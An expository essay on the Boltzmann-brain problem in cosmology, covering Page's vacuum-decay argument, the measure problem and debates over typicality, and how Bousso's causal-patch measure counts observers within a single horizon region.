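# Bousso's causal-patch measure as a reply to the Boltzmann-brain problem

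## The Boltzmann-brain problem and the need for a counting rule

A Boltzmann brain is a hypothetical observer that forms when particles in nearly empty space come together by chance as a working brain with false memories of an orderly past. It is named after Ludwig Boltzmann, the nineteenth-century physicist who explained heat by the random motion of particles. Several current theories of the universe imply that, over an unlimited future, Boltzmann brains will vastly outnumber ordinary observers, meaning those who evolved after a hot big bang. Cosmologists call this the Boltzmann-brain problem. There may be infinitely many observers of both kinds, so the problem depends on how one counts them. In 2006 Raphael Bousso proposed the causal-patch measure, which counts only what happens within a single causally connected region. Later that year Bousso and Freivogel used it to answer the Boltzmann-brain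 problem in *A paradox in the global description of the multiverse*.

### De Sitter space and its fluctuations

In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a positive cosmological constant, an energy that belongs to empty space. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, explains that doubling the volume of a box of particles halves their density but leaves the density of the cosmological constant unchanged. Matter therefore thins out as space grows, and in another ten billion years or so the cosmological constant will dominate completely. The universe will then settle into de Sitter space, which is almost empty and expands exponentially.

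De Sitter space has a horizon roughly ten billion light-years away, beyond which space expands too fast for light ever to reach the observer. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking showed that the horizon of a black hole gives off heat. Gary Gibbons and Hawking then found that the de Sitter horizon behaves similarly, so a detector floating in otherwise empty space would register thermal radiation. The temperature is T = ħH/2πk, where H is the expansion rate, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and k is Boltzmann's constant. A vacuum is a possible resting state of space, with its own particle physics and cosmological constant. For our own vacuum, *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (De Simone, Guth and colleagues, 2008) gives a temperature of 2.3 × 10^-30 K, about 10^30 times colder than the microwave radiation that fills space today.

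Any system with a temperature fluctuates, however cold it is. Its entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look alike from outside. Entropy tends to rise because far more arrangements correspond to high entropy than to low, but it occasionally falls by chance, and the probability of a drop ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS). Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimates the drop needed to form a brain by assuming that it contains at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, about a gram of matter, and dividing their energy by the de Sitter temperature. This gives ΔS ≈ 10^66 and so a rate of about e^(−10^66), which is so small that it hardly matters whether the rate is per second or per billion years.

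Whether Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers depends on how long the universe lasts. Carroll compares two universes, each as large as the part of ours that we can observe. One lasts 10^18 seconds, roughly the present age of the cosmos, and produces essentially no Boltzmann brains. The other lasts e^(10^122) seconds, the time in which a system with the entropy of our de Sitter space would return close to an earlier state. It produces about e^(10^122) Boltzmann brains, compared with between 10^11 and 10^124 ordinary observers. No plausible change in the definition of a brain would change which kind of observer is more common in either universe.

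There is serious doubt about whether the fluctuations that would produce Boltzmann brains happen at all. Carroll, with Kimberly Boddy and Jason Pollack, has argued that the quantum vacuum of de Sitter space is stationary. On their account, a detector placed in it would click, but without one nothing happens and no brain assembles. Other physicists interpret quantum mechanics differently and count such events as real. The argument also needs a theory with infinitely many independent quantum states. If the region inside the horizon has only finitely many and is all there is to describe, as Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind proposed, it never settles completely into the stationary vacuum, and the fluctuations return. The rest of the debate assumes that the fluctuations occur.

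### Why most of them would see nothing

Boltzmann suggested that the whole visible world might be a fluctuation in a universe otherwise in equilibrium. Arthur Eddington objected in 1931 that if a fluctuation only has to contain a physicist, we should expect the smallest one that does, with disorder everywhere else.

In Carroll's estimate, the entropy drop is proportional to mass, so the probability of a fluctuation falls exponentially as its mass increases. A fluctuation with the mass of two brains has a probability of e^(−2×10^66), which makes it rarer than a single brain by a factor of e^(10^66). Adding a limb, a room or a planet lowers the probability in the same way. Bousso and Freivogel, following Dyson and colleagues, note that a single galaxy is exponentially more likely to fluctuate into existence than the observed universe, and a lone brain is far more likely still. Almost all observers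 who arise in this way would therefore exist only briefly, in an empty world.

A fluctuation can produce a brain that seems to remember telescopes and star charts, or it can produce a furnished office with an astronomer in it. These are a tiny fraction of all fluctuations, but in an endless future their number also grows without limit.

### Page's argument

In *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* (2006), the physicist Don Page used the Boltzmann-brain problem to make a prediction about our own future. He began with a fixed comoving volume, a region that expands with the universe so that the same matter stays inside. Stars burn for a limited time, so only a finite number of ordinary observers ever live there. But the region keeps growing, in proportion to e^(3Ht) once de Sitter space has set in. Boltzmann brains form at a constant rate per unit of volume and time, however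 tiny, so their total has no upper limit.

The growth can stop only if our vacuum ends. A vacuum may decay by quantum tunnelling, much as a uranium nucleus does. A small bubble of a different vacuum appears and spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Let A be the rate at which such bubbles form per unit of four-dimensional volume (space multiplied by time). An event survives if no bubble has formed in the region of its past from which light could have reached it. If that region has four-dimensional volume V, the probability of survival is e^(−AV).

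The rest is a race between two exponentials. In de Sitter space, V grows by 4π/(3H^3) per unit of time, so the chance of survival falls as e^(−4πAt/3H^3) while the volume of the region grows as e^(3Ht). The expected surviving volume, added up over all time, stays finite only if decay wins:

A > 9H^4/4π.

Taking 1/H to be about 16 billion years, Page derives an upper limit on the half-life of the universe, counted from today. The limit is 15.7 billion years on the central measured values and 19 billion on the values most favourable to survival. Page calculates that at the slowest decay rate the latter values allow, there is currently about a one-in-a-billion chance per century that everyone dies at once, which amounts to an expected toll of about seven deaths per century.

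Page acknowledged that the result could be wrong. The cosmological constant might not be constant, for instance, or the comoving volume might be the wrong thing to hold fixed in an infinite universe. There is also a tiny chance that the region would one day tunnel back into rapid inflation and produce an infinite number of ordinary observers as well. Page proposed stopping the count before that could happen, but conceded that this was *ad hoc*. Bousso and Freivogel argued that if the result holds for our vacuum, it should hold for every vacuum that can support observers, and all of them would have to decay about as quickly as they expand. They called this conclusion "shocking", since one simple model of string theory gave our vacuum a lifetime of order e^(10^10). In a later survey, *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007), Page listed the causal patch among the possible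 solutions.

### Eternal inflation and the measure problem

Page's inequality also gives the threshold for eternal inflation. If a vacuum decays more slowly than this, bubbles keep forming but never fill space, because the space between them grows faster than they consume it. Inflation then ends inside each bubble but never everywhere. String theory may allow some 10^500 different vacua, and an eternally inflating universe would produce bubbles of them without end. The interior of a single bubble is an infinite space, which contains either no observers or infinitely many. There are therefore infinitely many ordinary observers as well as infinitely many Boltzmann brains.

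A ratio of two infinite numbers has no definite value, because the result depends on the order of counting. When the whole numbers are counted in their usual order, the share that are even approaches one half. If two odd numbers come before each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, and so on), every whole number still appears exactly once, but the share of even numbers approaches one third. With a thousand odd numbers before each even one, it approaches one in 1,001. Similarly, if there are infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains, changing the order of counting can make either kind as rare as one likes without adding or removing a single observer.

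Unlike the whole numbers, events in an inflating universe have no customary order, because relativity supplies no universal clock. A cosmologist has to choose a cutoff that leaves a finite number of events, take the ratio, and find the value it approaches as the cutoff recedes. Such a rule is called a measure, and the measure problem is the question of which rule is right. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, give an example in which the choice reverses the answer. Every bubble collides with infinitely many others, so one may ask whether we should expect to live in a region affected by a collision. The probability is exponentially small if one counts everything before a given time, but living in such a region is practically certain if one averages over the paths of freely falling objects that start where the bubble formed.

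There is no agreed principle from which to derive the measure, so Bousso and colleagues propose to treat it like any other hypothesis. They would try a simple measure, work out what it predicts, and discard it if observation disagrees. De Simone and colleagues use the number of Boltzmann brains as one such test, and would discard any measure under which Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers.

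### What is wrong with being outnumbered

The test counts it against a theory if most observers are Boltzmann brains. The usual justification is typicality, the assumption that we should reason as if we were picked at random from all observers with our evidence. De Simone and colleagues apply it to an observer about to make her next observation. If the theory is true, infinitely many Boltzmann brains share her exact memories and thoughts, and nothing she knows distinguishes her from them. She should then expect her next experience to be incoherent. Since it is coherent, the theory fails the test.

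Carroll does not think the evidence can rule the theory out. If the astronomer looks again and the microwave background is still there, that doesn't settle the matter, because in a universe dominated by fluctuations, most observers who remember making that same check are fluctuations too. He objects instead that the theory is "cognitively unstable". Someone who accepts it on the strength of physics must conclude that they are probably a fluctuation, that their knowledge of physics came together by accident, and that they never had grounds for accepting the theory. This does not prove the theory false, but Carroll advises giving it a prior probability of zero, or close to it, before looking at any data.

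Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, accepts the instability argument but considers it unnecessary, because ordinary Bayesian reasoning already rules out such theories. Page asks how probable an orderly observation is among all the observations a theory predicts, and the probability is almost zero if Boltzmann brains dominate. Carroll instead takes the orderly observation as given and asks who is likely to be having it.

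### The dispute over typicality

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, reject the assumption itself. They imagine two theories of life in the solar system, one of which predicts a huge population in the atmosphere of Jupiter. If we must be typical, that theory is disfavored before anyone has looked at Jupiter, because it makes humans a small minority. Hartle and Srednicki find this absurd. With H humans and J Jovians, multiplying the theory's likelihood by H/(H + J) would be correct if someone had drawn one being at random from the whole population, but nobody did. They add that they are both human, yet nobody would square the factor for that reason. They use the term "selection fallacy" for treating ourselves as the outcome of a random draw.

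On their view, a theory should be judged only by how well it accounts for our data. Boltzmann brains that experience something else are irrelevant, and two theories that both make it certain that our data occur somewhere are equally good, however many times the data occur in each.

Bousso and colleagues reply that this would make it impossible to test theories by experiment. Suppose one theory gives an electron a tiny probability ε of being found with spin up, another gives spin down the same tiny probability, and a laboratory finds spin up. Normally this counts heavily against the first theory. But if all that matters is whether some laboratory somewhere finds spin up, the relevant probability is 1 − (1 − ε)^L, where L is the number of laboratories in the universe. This probability grows with L, so building a second laboratory would make the results from both less informative. If ε is one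 in a million and L is a trillion, the first theory makes it practically certain that some laboratory finds spin up. No single measurement could then count against either theory, and nobody could say how many repetitions would be enough without first knowing L.

Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, argues that Hartle and Srednicki go wrong by not requiring a theory's likelihoods for all possible observations to add up to one. Barlow (2024) also faults how Hartle and Srednicki handle what an observer learns from an observation, in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, a mathematical treatment of reasoning by observers who may have copies.

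Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin offer an answer to the Jovian objection in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007). They suggest giving a theory a higher prior probability the more observers it contains, so that it need not incur a penalty for making us rare. They call this assumption controversial, and it is awkward to use here because, as Carroll points out, it would also cancel the penalty on theories full of Boltzmann brains.

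A narrower form of typicality is easier to defend. The laboratory argument requires only that we be typical among those who run the same experiment, and Carroll similarly restricts the comparison to observers who have exactly our data. This excludes Jovians, because we know we are not Jovians, but still includes Boltzmann brains with our memories. Hartle and Srednicki's example is therefore a good objection to counting every intelligent being alike, but it does not address the hardest part of the Boltzmann-brain problem.

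### Should counting fix our beliefs at all?

Since 2024 several authors have questioned the step from the number of Boltzmann brains to the belief that we are probably among them. In *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, Rovelli and Wolpert (2024) call the usual reasoning circular. We know the laws of physics only because we trust our records of past experiments, but the argument uses those laws to conclude that the records are probably false. It therefore relies on laws while rejecting the evidence for them. This is close to Carroll's point, but Rovelli and Wolpert conclude instead that the argument gives nobody a reason to think they are a Boltzmann brain. In *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, Jones and Müller (2024) accept that consistency may reassure us about whether we are Boltzmann brains. They maintain that cognitive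 instability still threatens any cosmological model that predicts too many Boltzmann brains.

Markus Müller has a more radical answer, which the philosopher Kelvin McQueen disputes in a joint paper (McQueen and Müller 2026, in *Realism about the external world*). Müller observes that a complete physical description of the universe specifies how many copies of a person exist but not which one that person should expect to be. Counting them equally is an extra principle. Müller would replace it with a rule of induction, under which a future experience is more probable if a shorter computer program could continue the person's present state into it. Orderly futures need shorter programs than the chaos around a dissolving brain, so a person should expect ordinary experience to continue however many Boltzmann brains there are. McQueen objects that a person's state includes more than the person is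 aware of. A brain in the void might carry traces of its surroundings, which would make its dissolution the predictable continuation. Müller replies that nearly all such brains would be uncorrelated with their surroundings. McQueen also doubts that the probabilities are well defined in a theory that has no account of the self they apply to, and Müller grants that this needs more work.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, reach a similar conclusion without Müller's metaphysics. They consider a reasoner who treats every possible state of the universe as equally likely. Even if the universe contains no Boltzmann brains, this reasoner must expect all apparent order to dissolve immediately. Knowing the laws of physics does not help, and a gigabyte of reliable memory barely helps. The reasoner also needs a prior preference for simple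 regularities. They argue that someone with that preference will go on making ordinary inferences even in a universe known to be full of Boltzmann brains, so the number of Boltzmann brains is no reason to reject a model. Their case that every cosmology needs some such preference is persuasive. Their conclusion about rejecting models is harder to accept, because De Simone and colleagues' observer already trusts induction, and induction led her to a theory in which most of her copies are about to dissolve.

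Giving up counting would also create a problem for the multiverse explanation of the cosmological constant. In 1987 Steven Weinberg calculated how large the constant could be before it prevented galaxies from forming, and the value that astronomers later measured is not far below that limit. As Janssen sets out, the multiverse explains this only if our bubble is typical of those that contain galaxies. A cosmologist who refuses to count observers when they are Boltzmann brains needs a reason to keep counting them in this explanation. Bousso counts observers in both cases but changes the region in which they are counted.

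## How the causal patch assigns probabilities

### The argument from black holes

Bousso's reason for counting within a single region comes from black holes. A black hole slowly evaporates by giving off Hawking radiation, and there is considerable evidence that the radiation carries away, in scrambled form, the complete quantum state of whatever fell in. Yet someone who falls into a large black hole along with a collapsing star should notice nothing unusual at the horizon and find the star intact on the other side. Bousso and Freivogel describe the resulting paradox, in which the star's quantum state at a certain moment exists both inside the black hole and in the radiation outside. Spacetime is only slightly curved in both places, so the known laws of physics should hold in both.

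Quantum mechanics does not allow such copying because it is linear. Suppose a machine could copy a spin that points up and a spin that points down. Given a superposition of up and down, it would produce a superposition of "both up" and "both down", which is a different state from two separate copies of the original.

In *Gedanken Experiments Involving Black Holes* (1993), Susskind and Thorlacius asked whether anyone could observe the duplication. An observer might wait outside until the radiation has returned some of the information, then jump in and look for the original. They found that this observer hits the singularity before finding the original. The contradiction therefore appears only in a description that covers both the inside and the outside. Physicists call this idea black hole complementarity.

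Bousso and Susskind later argued in *The Multiverse Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2011) that the restriction to what one observer can access must apply everywhere. A large black hole contains wide regions of almost flat space that no single observer can survey. If we could legitimately describe all of such a region at once, we could do the same in any other nearly flat space.

In *Eternal inflation* (2006), Bousso, Freivogel and Yang give a further reason against a global time cutoff, one that does not depend on copying. They imagine dropping an electron and a measuring device into a black hole. After crossing the horizon, the device measures the electron's spin and moves a neutron star to one of two places, depending on the result. An observer who stays outside never learns the result and so cannot determine the gravitational field inside. In eternal inflation, bubbles beyond the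 horizon likewise form at random, so a single observer cannot assign the rest of the universe the definite geometry that a global time cutoff requires.

These arguments are not enough to justify the measure. *Unpacking Black Hole Complementarity* (2022) separates the claim that no observer can ever encounter the contradiction from the stronger claim that the inside and outside descriptions are both true of the same world. Neither claim determines how to count observers in cosmology. Bousso and Freivogel explicitly go further and do not regard the regions beyond the horizon as part of reality. They also concede that nobody had found a paradox in cosmology as sharp as the one about copying, and they offer the Boltzmann-brain problem to fill that gap. *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (2010) points out another way in which the analogy is loose. In the black-hole case, one chooses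 an observer and then draws the region around that observer, who can never leave it. With the measure, one starts with a region and then looks for observers inside it.

Since 2012 physicists have also known that complementarity does not resolve every paradox about black holes. Bousso (2012), in *Complementarity Is Not Enough*, considers a black hole that has lost more than half its surface area. If no information is lost, the zone just outside the horizon must be maximally entangled with the radiation that has already escaped, meaning that their quantum states are as strongly correlated as possible. For an infalling observer to cross the horizon unharmed, the zone must also be maximally entangled with the interior, but it cannot be maximally entangled with both. Describing one observer at a time does not help, because an infalling observer can examine the zone and still have time to turn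 back. Bousso still considers the restriction to one region necessary, because the copying paradox remains without it.

### One worldline and its tree of decays

Bousso's 2006 paper, *Holographic probabilities in eternal inflation*, follows a single worldline, the path of one freely falling object. The worldline may pass through many metastable vacua, each of which eventually decays into another vacuum. It ends in a terminal vacuum, which does not decay and typically has a zero or negative cosmological constant. Bousso asks how likely the worldline is to enter each vacuum, and then how likely observers are to emerge there.

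Let κ_ij be the probability per unit of time that a worldline in vacuum j enters vacuum i. Dividing κ_ij by j's total decay rate gives η_ij, the share of j's decays that lead to i. This removes j's lifetime from the calculation, so a vacuum that lasts a second and one that lasts e^(10^10) years are treated the same if they decay into the same vacua in the same proportions.

The possible histories form a tree. Its root is the starting vacuum, and each branch is a decay labelled with its share η. The probability of a path is the product of the shares along it. A vacuum's raw probability is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that end at it. Dividing each raw probability by the total for all vacua makes them sum to one.

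Bousso's example has two metastable vacua, A and B, and a terminal vacuum, Z. A always decays to B. B decays to A with probability ε and to Z with probability 1 − ε. Take ε = 0.01 and start in A. The worldline is certain to enter B, has a 1% chance of returning to A and entering B a second time, a 0.01% chance of a third entry, and so on. The raw value for B is therefore 1 + 0.01 + 0.0001 + …, or about 1.0101. The value for A is 0.0101, and for Z it is exactly 1, because every worldline ends there. If the worldline starts in B instead, the start does not count as an entry, so A and B both have a raw value of 0.0101 and Z again has 1. The probabilities are:

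| Starting vacuum | A | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 50% | 49.5% |
| B | 1% | 1% | 98% |

A matrix equation gives the same result without drawing the tree. Let P(0) be a column of numbers with a 1 for the starting vacuum and 0 for the others. Multiplying it by the matrix η gives the probabilities after one decay, multiplying again gives those after two, and the raw probabilities are the sum

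P = ηP(0) + η²P(0) + η³P(0) + …

Multiplying this series by η gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting one from the other leaves

(1 − η)P = ηP(0).

If we start in A, this becomes P_A = 0.01 P_B, P_B = 1 + P_A and P_Z = 0.99 P_B. Solving these equations gives the raw values above.

If there are no terminal vacua, the worldline never ends and the sum is infinite. In that case, Bousso cuts off each branch where it first returns to the starting vacuum. The final probabilities are then the same for every starting vacuum. However, string theory has terminal vacua, so the probabilities still depend on the starting vacuum.

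### Weighting by entropy

Bousso uses thermodynamics to estimate the chance that observers emerge. This avoids having to specify what life requires, which is hard for vacua with unfamiliar particles and forces. Whatever observers consist of, they must store and process information, which uses up free energy. The number of operations they can perform depends on the free energy they use divided by the temperature at which they use it, and this ratio is the entropy they produce.

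Bousso therefore weights each vacuum by ΔS, the entropy produced in its causal diamond. The diamond contains every point that can receive a signal from an early event on the worldline and send one to a late event on it. ΔS is the entropy that leaves through the top of the diamond minus the entropy that enters through the bottom. The probability of observing vacuum i is proportional to p_i ΔS_i, where p_i is the probability from the tree. For a vacuum with positive cosmological constant Λ, the entropy cannot exceed 3π/Λ in Planck units, so the weight is finite.

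The 2006 paper considers observers who live between the formation of a bubble and the time its contents reach thermal equilibrium. It does not discuss Boltzmann brains, which form afterwards. *Cycles in the Multiverse* (2011) gives a similar motive for counting only entries into a vacuum. Because ordinary observers can live only soon after inflation, the length of the empty de Sitter phase that follows does not matter. That reasoning fails if observers can also fluctuate into existence during the empty phase.

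### The Feldstein–Hall–Watari problem

Bousso does set out to resolve a paradox about the volume that inflation creates. Inside a bubble, a limited period of inflation can smooth out space before filling it with hot matter. Inflation also leaves slight differences in density, about one part in 100,000 in our universe, which later grow into galaxies. If a measure counts observers by volume, a vacuum with more inflation has more observers and so a higher probability.

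Feldstein, Hall and Watari worked out the consequence for a simple model in *Density Perturbations and the Cosmological Constant from Inflationary Landscapes* (2005). The energy that drives inflation in this model is m²φ², where φ is the strength of a field and m differs between regions. The size of the density differences, σ, is roughly m in Planck units. The field can start as high as about 1/√σ; above that, random quantum jumps outweigh its steady decline. Space stretches by a factor of e about φ² times, which can reach about 1/σ, giving a volume of roughly e^(1/σ).

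Galaxies suitable for life can form if σ is between about 10^-6 and 10^-4. The volume factor is e^(100,000) at our value of 10^-5, but e^(1,000,000) at 10^-6. By this count, only about one in e^(1,000,000) of the observers in this range would see a value of 10^-5 or more. The volume factor also favours values below 10^-6, so most observers would live where σ is even smaller and would owe their existence to an extremely rare clump of matter in an otherwise barren universe. Other models favour large values of σ.

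Counting only what lies inside a causal diamond removes the exponential factor. Some inflation still helps, because it delays the point at which the curvature of space would dilute matter and stop galaxies from forming. Once that delay lasts until the cosmological constant takes over, further inflation only adds volume outside the diamond. Bousso and Freivogel compare a vacuum where space stretches by a factor of e a billion times with one where it does so 60 times. All else being equal, counting by volume makes the vacuum with more inflation about e^(10^9) times more probable, while counting in the diamond gives it no such advantage. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2008), in *Properties of the scale factor measure*, note that the lack of this advantage leaves open the possibility of detecting slight spatial curvature, which very long inflation would have erased.

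The problem is a weaker argument for the patch than it may seem, because it could result from sampling models of inflation too naively, as Bousso and Freivogel acknowledge. Feldstein and colleagues themselves suggested two ways to avoid it while still counting by volume: earlier eternal inflation might select almost a single vacuum, or the amount of inflation might vary between vacua without changing σ.

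### Counting events inside the patch

Later work replaced the entropy weighting with a direct count. Bousso and Yang (2009), in *Global-Local Duality in Eternal Inflation*, define the causal patch as every point after some initial surface from which a signal could reach the worldline at some time. The relative probability of two types of event, I and J, is

p_I / p_J = ⟨N_I⟩ / ⟨N_J⟩,

where N_I is the number of events of type I in the patch. The angle brackets denote an average over everything that might happen. One imagines starting the same worldline from the same initial state many times, letting quantum chance decide when and how each vacuum decays, and averaging the number of events. The causal diamond leaves out some of the earliest part of the patch, which makes no practical difference to this count.

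With entropy weighting, a vacuum receives a fixed weight each time the worldline enters it. The event count includes everything that happens while the worldline stays there, such as laboratory measurements and the formation of Boltzmann brains. The horizon of de Sitter space has a constant size, so Boltzmann brains form inside it at a constant average rate, and their expected number grows with the vacuum's lifetime. Counting events therefore makes the probabilities depend on vacuum lifetimes again, which the 2006 calculation had removed, and requires deciding what qualifies as an observer, which Bousso had hoped to avoid.

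Taking the average involves a disputed choice, which Freivogel compares to the Sleeping Beauty problem in *Making predictions in the multiverse* (2011). In that problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should give tails a probability of 1/2 or 2/3. In Freivogel's version, God tosses a coin and makes one Earth on heads, or two Earths far apart on tails. The expected number of Earths with a twin is 1/2 × 2 = 1, and the expected number without one is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. Freivogel concludes that we should assign a probability of 2/3 to another Earth existing.

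The causal patch works the same way, because it takes a ratio of expected numbers. Page describes an alternative in *Agnesi Weighting for the Measure Problem of Cosmology* (2010), which is to find the fraction of each kind of observation within each history and then average the fractions. This gives 1/2 for the two Earths. The two methods can give very different results for Boltzmann brains. Suppose that out of a million equally likely histories, one contains only a trillion Boltzmann brains, and each of the others contains one ordinary observer. Averaging the numbers makes Boltzmann brains about a million times more common than ordinary observers. Averaging the fractions gives an observer a one-in-a-million chance of being a Boltzmann brain.

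### Worldlines that never end

A worldline that enters a vacuum with a cosmological constant of exactly zero may continue forever. Its patch can then contain infinitely many observers, and the ratio becomes undefined again. Freivogel therefore restricts the rule to worldlines of finite length. A negative cosmological constant does not cause this problem, because space collapses in a big crunch after a finite time.

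Bousso and Freivogel had argued that the infinity would not arise because observers cannot exist in supersymmetric vacua, which have an exact symmetry between two basic classes of particle. Vacua with a zero cosmological constant must be supersymmetric. But a bubble that contains observers might collide with such a vacuum, and part of the bubble would then lie within the infinite patch. In *Complementarity in the Multiverse*, Bousso (2009) called the assumption that these regions contain no observations perhaps the least satisfying solution.

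The "census taker" proposal instead uses the infinite worldlines. It counts only events that can send a signal to such a worldline before a given time, then lets that time grow without limit. Freivogel objects that whether we are counted would depend on the tension of the wall between our bubble and a neighboring one. If the tension is too high, the wall accelerates away from us and almost no signal gets through. Excluding infinite worldlines avoids this problem, but it is a stipulation. A worldline has some chance of never ending under any reasonable initial conditions, so the rule discards histories that are possible under the theory.

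### The choice of starting vacuum

In the example with A, B and Z, the probability of B is 50% or 1% depending on where the worldline starts. Vilenkin, in *A measure of the multiverse* (2006), considers this a defect. In the global picture, eternal inflation eventually produces the same mixture of bubbles from almost any initial conditions, and Vilenkin requires the probabilities to be equally independent of them.

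Bousso had already answered that neither observation nor theory gives grounds for requiring predictions to be independent of the universe's initial state, which he treated as a separate problem. Freivogel goes further and treats the universal late-time mixture as a product of the same global picture that created the infinities. This position is consistent, but it makes the measure incomplete, because two cosmologists who agree on every vacuum and decay rate could still make different predictions if they assume different initial states.

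In 2009 Bousso found a way to fix the starting vacuum by relating the patch to a global time cutoff. Imagine a large number of worldlines leaving an initial surface. For any event Q, let f be the fraction of them that at some time enter the region that Q can influence. The light-cone time of Q is

t = −(1/3) ln f.

Expansion carries the worldlines apart, so later events can influence fewer of them, and f falls by a factor of about 20 with each unit of light-cone time. The light-cone time cutoff counts all events before time t and then lets t go to infinity.

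Bousso's first argument for the equivalence covered only regions that expand everywhere and look the same in all directions. Bousso and Yang then proved it without those restrictions. Each worldline has a causal patch, and Q lies in that patch exactly when the worldline enters the region that Q can influence, so f is also the fraction of patches that contain Q. Averaging over patches gives each event a weight of f = e^(−3t), so later events count for less. The global cutoff instead gives every event before the cutoff the same weight.

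The two methods still agree, because at late times the number of events of every type grows at the same rate. If the number of type I is C_I e^(γt), its total weight in the patches is proportional to

C_I ∫ γe^((γ−3)t) dt.

The integral is the same for every type of event, so it cancels in a ratio, leaving C_I/C_J. The global cutoff gives the same ratio. Terminal vacua remove some of the expanding space, which makes γ slightly less than 3 and the integral finite. The proof does not cover the interiors of bubbles with zero cosmological constant, where both methods can give infinite answers.

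The causal patch measure is equivalent to the light-cone time cutoff only if the patches start from the mixture of vacua found at late light-cone time. Decay rates differ so greatly that almost every horizon-sized region in that mixture is in the longest-lived vacuum with a positive cosmological constant. The equivalent causal patch therefore starts in that vacuum.

Bousso and Yang stress that two equivalent measures may both be wrong. The causal patch is also not the only local measure with a global counterpart. Bousso and colleagues had already shown that, where space is expanding everywhere, counting events in a tube of fixed volume around a worldline is equivalent to a cutoff based on how much space has expanded. Bousso considers the result for the causal patch more significant because the two measures were motivated separately, the patch by work on black holes and light-cone time by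 an analogy with a theory in which the boundary of a spacetime encodes what happens inside it. In *Boundary definition of a multiverse measure*, Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010) later defined light-cone time from volumes on the future boundary of the multiverse, without using a family of worldlines. In a simplified model of the multiverse, the two definitions gave the same probabilities.

Bousso can use the equivalence to answer Vilenkin's objection, but this somewhat weakens his original argument for the patch. He had rejected the global description because it appeared to copy quantum information, but now used it to choose the starting vacuum. He replies that the copying is a very subtle quantum effect and need not make the global picture useless for other purposes. If so, the copying paradox alone is not a strong reason to reject global ways of counting observers. The choice of starting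 vacuum also matters for Boltzmann brains, since they have the most time to form in the longest-lived vacuum.

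## Whether ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains

### One bubble can replace the whole patch

Once our universe settles into de Sitter space, the causal patch stops growing, because it reaches only as far as the horizon. Space as a whole keeps expanding exponentially. Bousso and Freivogel base their answer to the Boltzmann-brain problem on this difference.

As Linde explains in *Sinks in the Landscape, Boltzmann Brains, and the Cosmological Constant Problem* (2006), a bubble of new vacuum fills only a limited share of the expanding space, and bubbles that form later fill exponentially smaller shares. This is why Page needed our vacuum to decay within about 20 billion years. Inside the causal patch, however, a single bubble soon reaches the horizon and replaces everything.

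The patch has no expansion factor like the e^(3Ht) in Page's calculation. If its vacuum decays with probability κ per unit of time, it survives for a time t with probability e^(−κt). If Boltzmann brains form in the patch at an average rate r, their expected number is

r ∫ e^(−κt) dt = r/κ,

which is finite however slowly the vacuum decays. It is less than one if the average lifetime of the vacuum, 1/κ, is shorter than the average wait for a brain, 1/r.

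Bousso and Freivogel estimate this wait as e^(ER), where E is the energy of the brain and R is the radius of the horizon, in units where ħ and the speed of light equal one. The temperature of de Sitter space is proportional to 1/R, so this is essentially the estimate Carroll used. In our vacuum ER is about 10^66 for a one-gram brain and roughly 10^70 for an observer with the mass of a person. The vacuum can therefore last for an enormous time without causing a problem.

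The limit is tighter in vacua with a larger cosmological constant, which are hotter and have smaller horizons. Bousso and Freivogel give the example of a 100-kilogram observer who just fits inside a horizon one metre in radius. There the wait for a Boltzmann brain is only about e^(10^45), so that vacuum would have to decay much sooner than ours.

They also suspected that every global way of counting would fail unless all vacua with observers decayed about as fast as Page required. Linde gave a counterexample the following month. If one counts everything before a given time on the clocks of freely falling objects, the fastest-expanding vacuum produces most of the volume. It keeps producing new regions that contain ordinary observers, and these always outnumber the older, emptier regions. Linde puts the ratio of Boltzmann brains to ordinary observers at about 10^(−10^50), regardless of how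 fast vacua decay. That measure has a different fault, the youngness paradox, but it shows that avoiding Boltzmann brains does not by itself require a local measure.

### The ratio of Boltzmann brains to ordinary observers

A worldline may pass through many vacua, so the full calculation has to add up the observers in all of them. Bousso and colleagues did this in 2008. Let b_i and d_i be the numbers of Boltzmann brains and bubbles of new vacuum, respectively, that form in vacuum i per unit of four-dimensional volume. If the horizon encloses a volume V, the worldline stays in the vacuum for an average time of 1/(d_i V), and b_i V Boltzmann brains form in the patch per unit of time. V cancels when these are multiplied, so each visit produces b_i/d_i Boltzmann brains on average.

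Let n_i be the expected number of visits to vacuum i, and o_i the number of ordinary observers per visit. Then

Boltzmann brains / ordinary observers ≈ Σ n_i (b_i/d_i) / Σ n_i o_i.

The n_i are the raw values from Bousso's tree of decays, except that the initial stay in the starting vacuum counts as a visit.

If a Boltzmann brain takes e^(10^70) years to form and a vacuum like ours lasts e^(10^60) years, the expected number of Boltzmann brains in a single visit to that vacuum is e^(10^60 − 10^70). Since 10^60 is a ten-billionth of 10^70, this is practically e^(−10^70), or none. If the vacuum instead lasts e^(10^80) years, the expected number is e^(10^80 − 10^70), which is practically e^(10^80). Freivogel estimates that our patch contains about 10^22 ordinary Earths, or roughly e^51, and multiplying by the population of each Earth would make no noticeable difference to the comparison.

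Ordinary observers and Boltzmann brains would be about equally numerous only if the two exponents agreed almost exactly. Otherwise, according to Bousso and colleagues, one group would vastly outnumber the other. It also hardly matters whether the times are in seconds or billions of years, or exactly how much a brain weighs, unless the lifetime of the vacuum is close to the time a brain takes to form.

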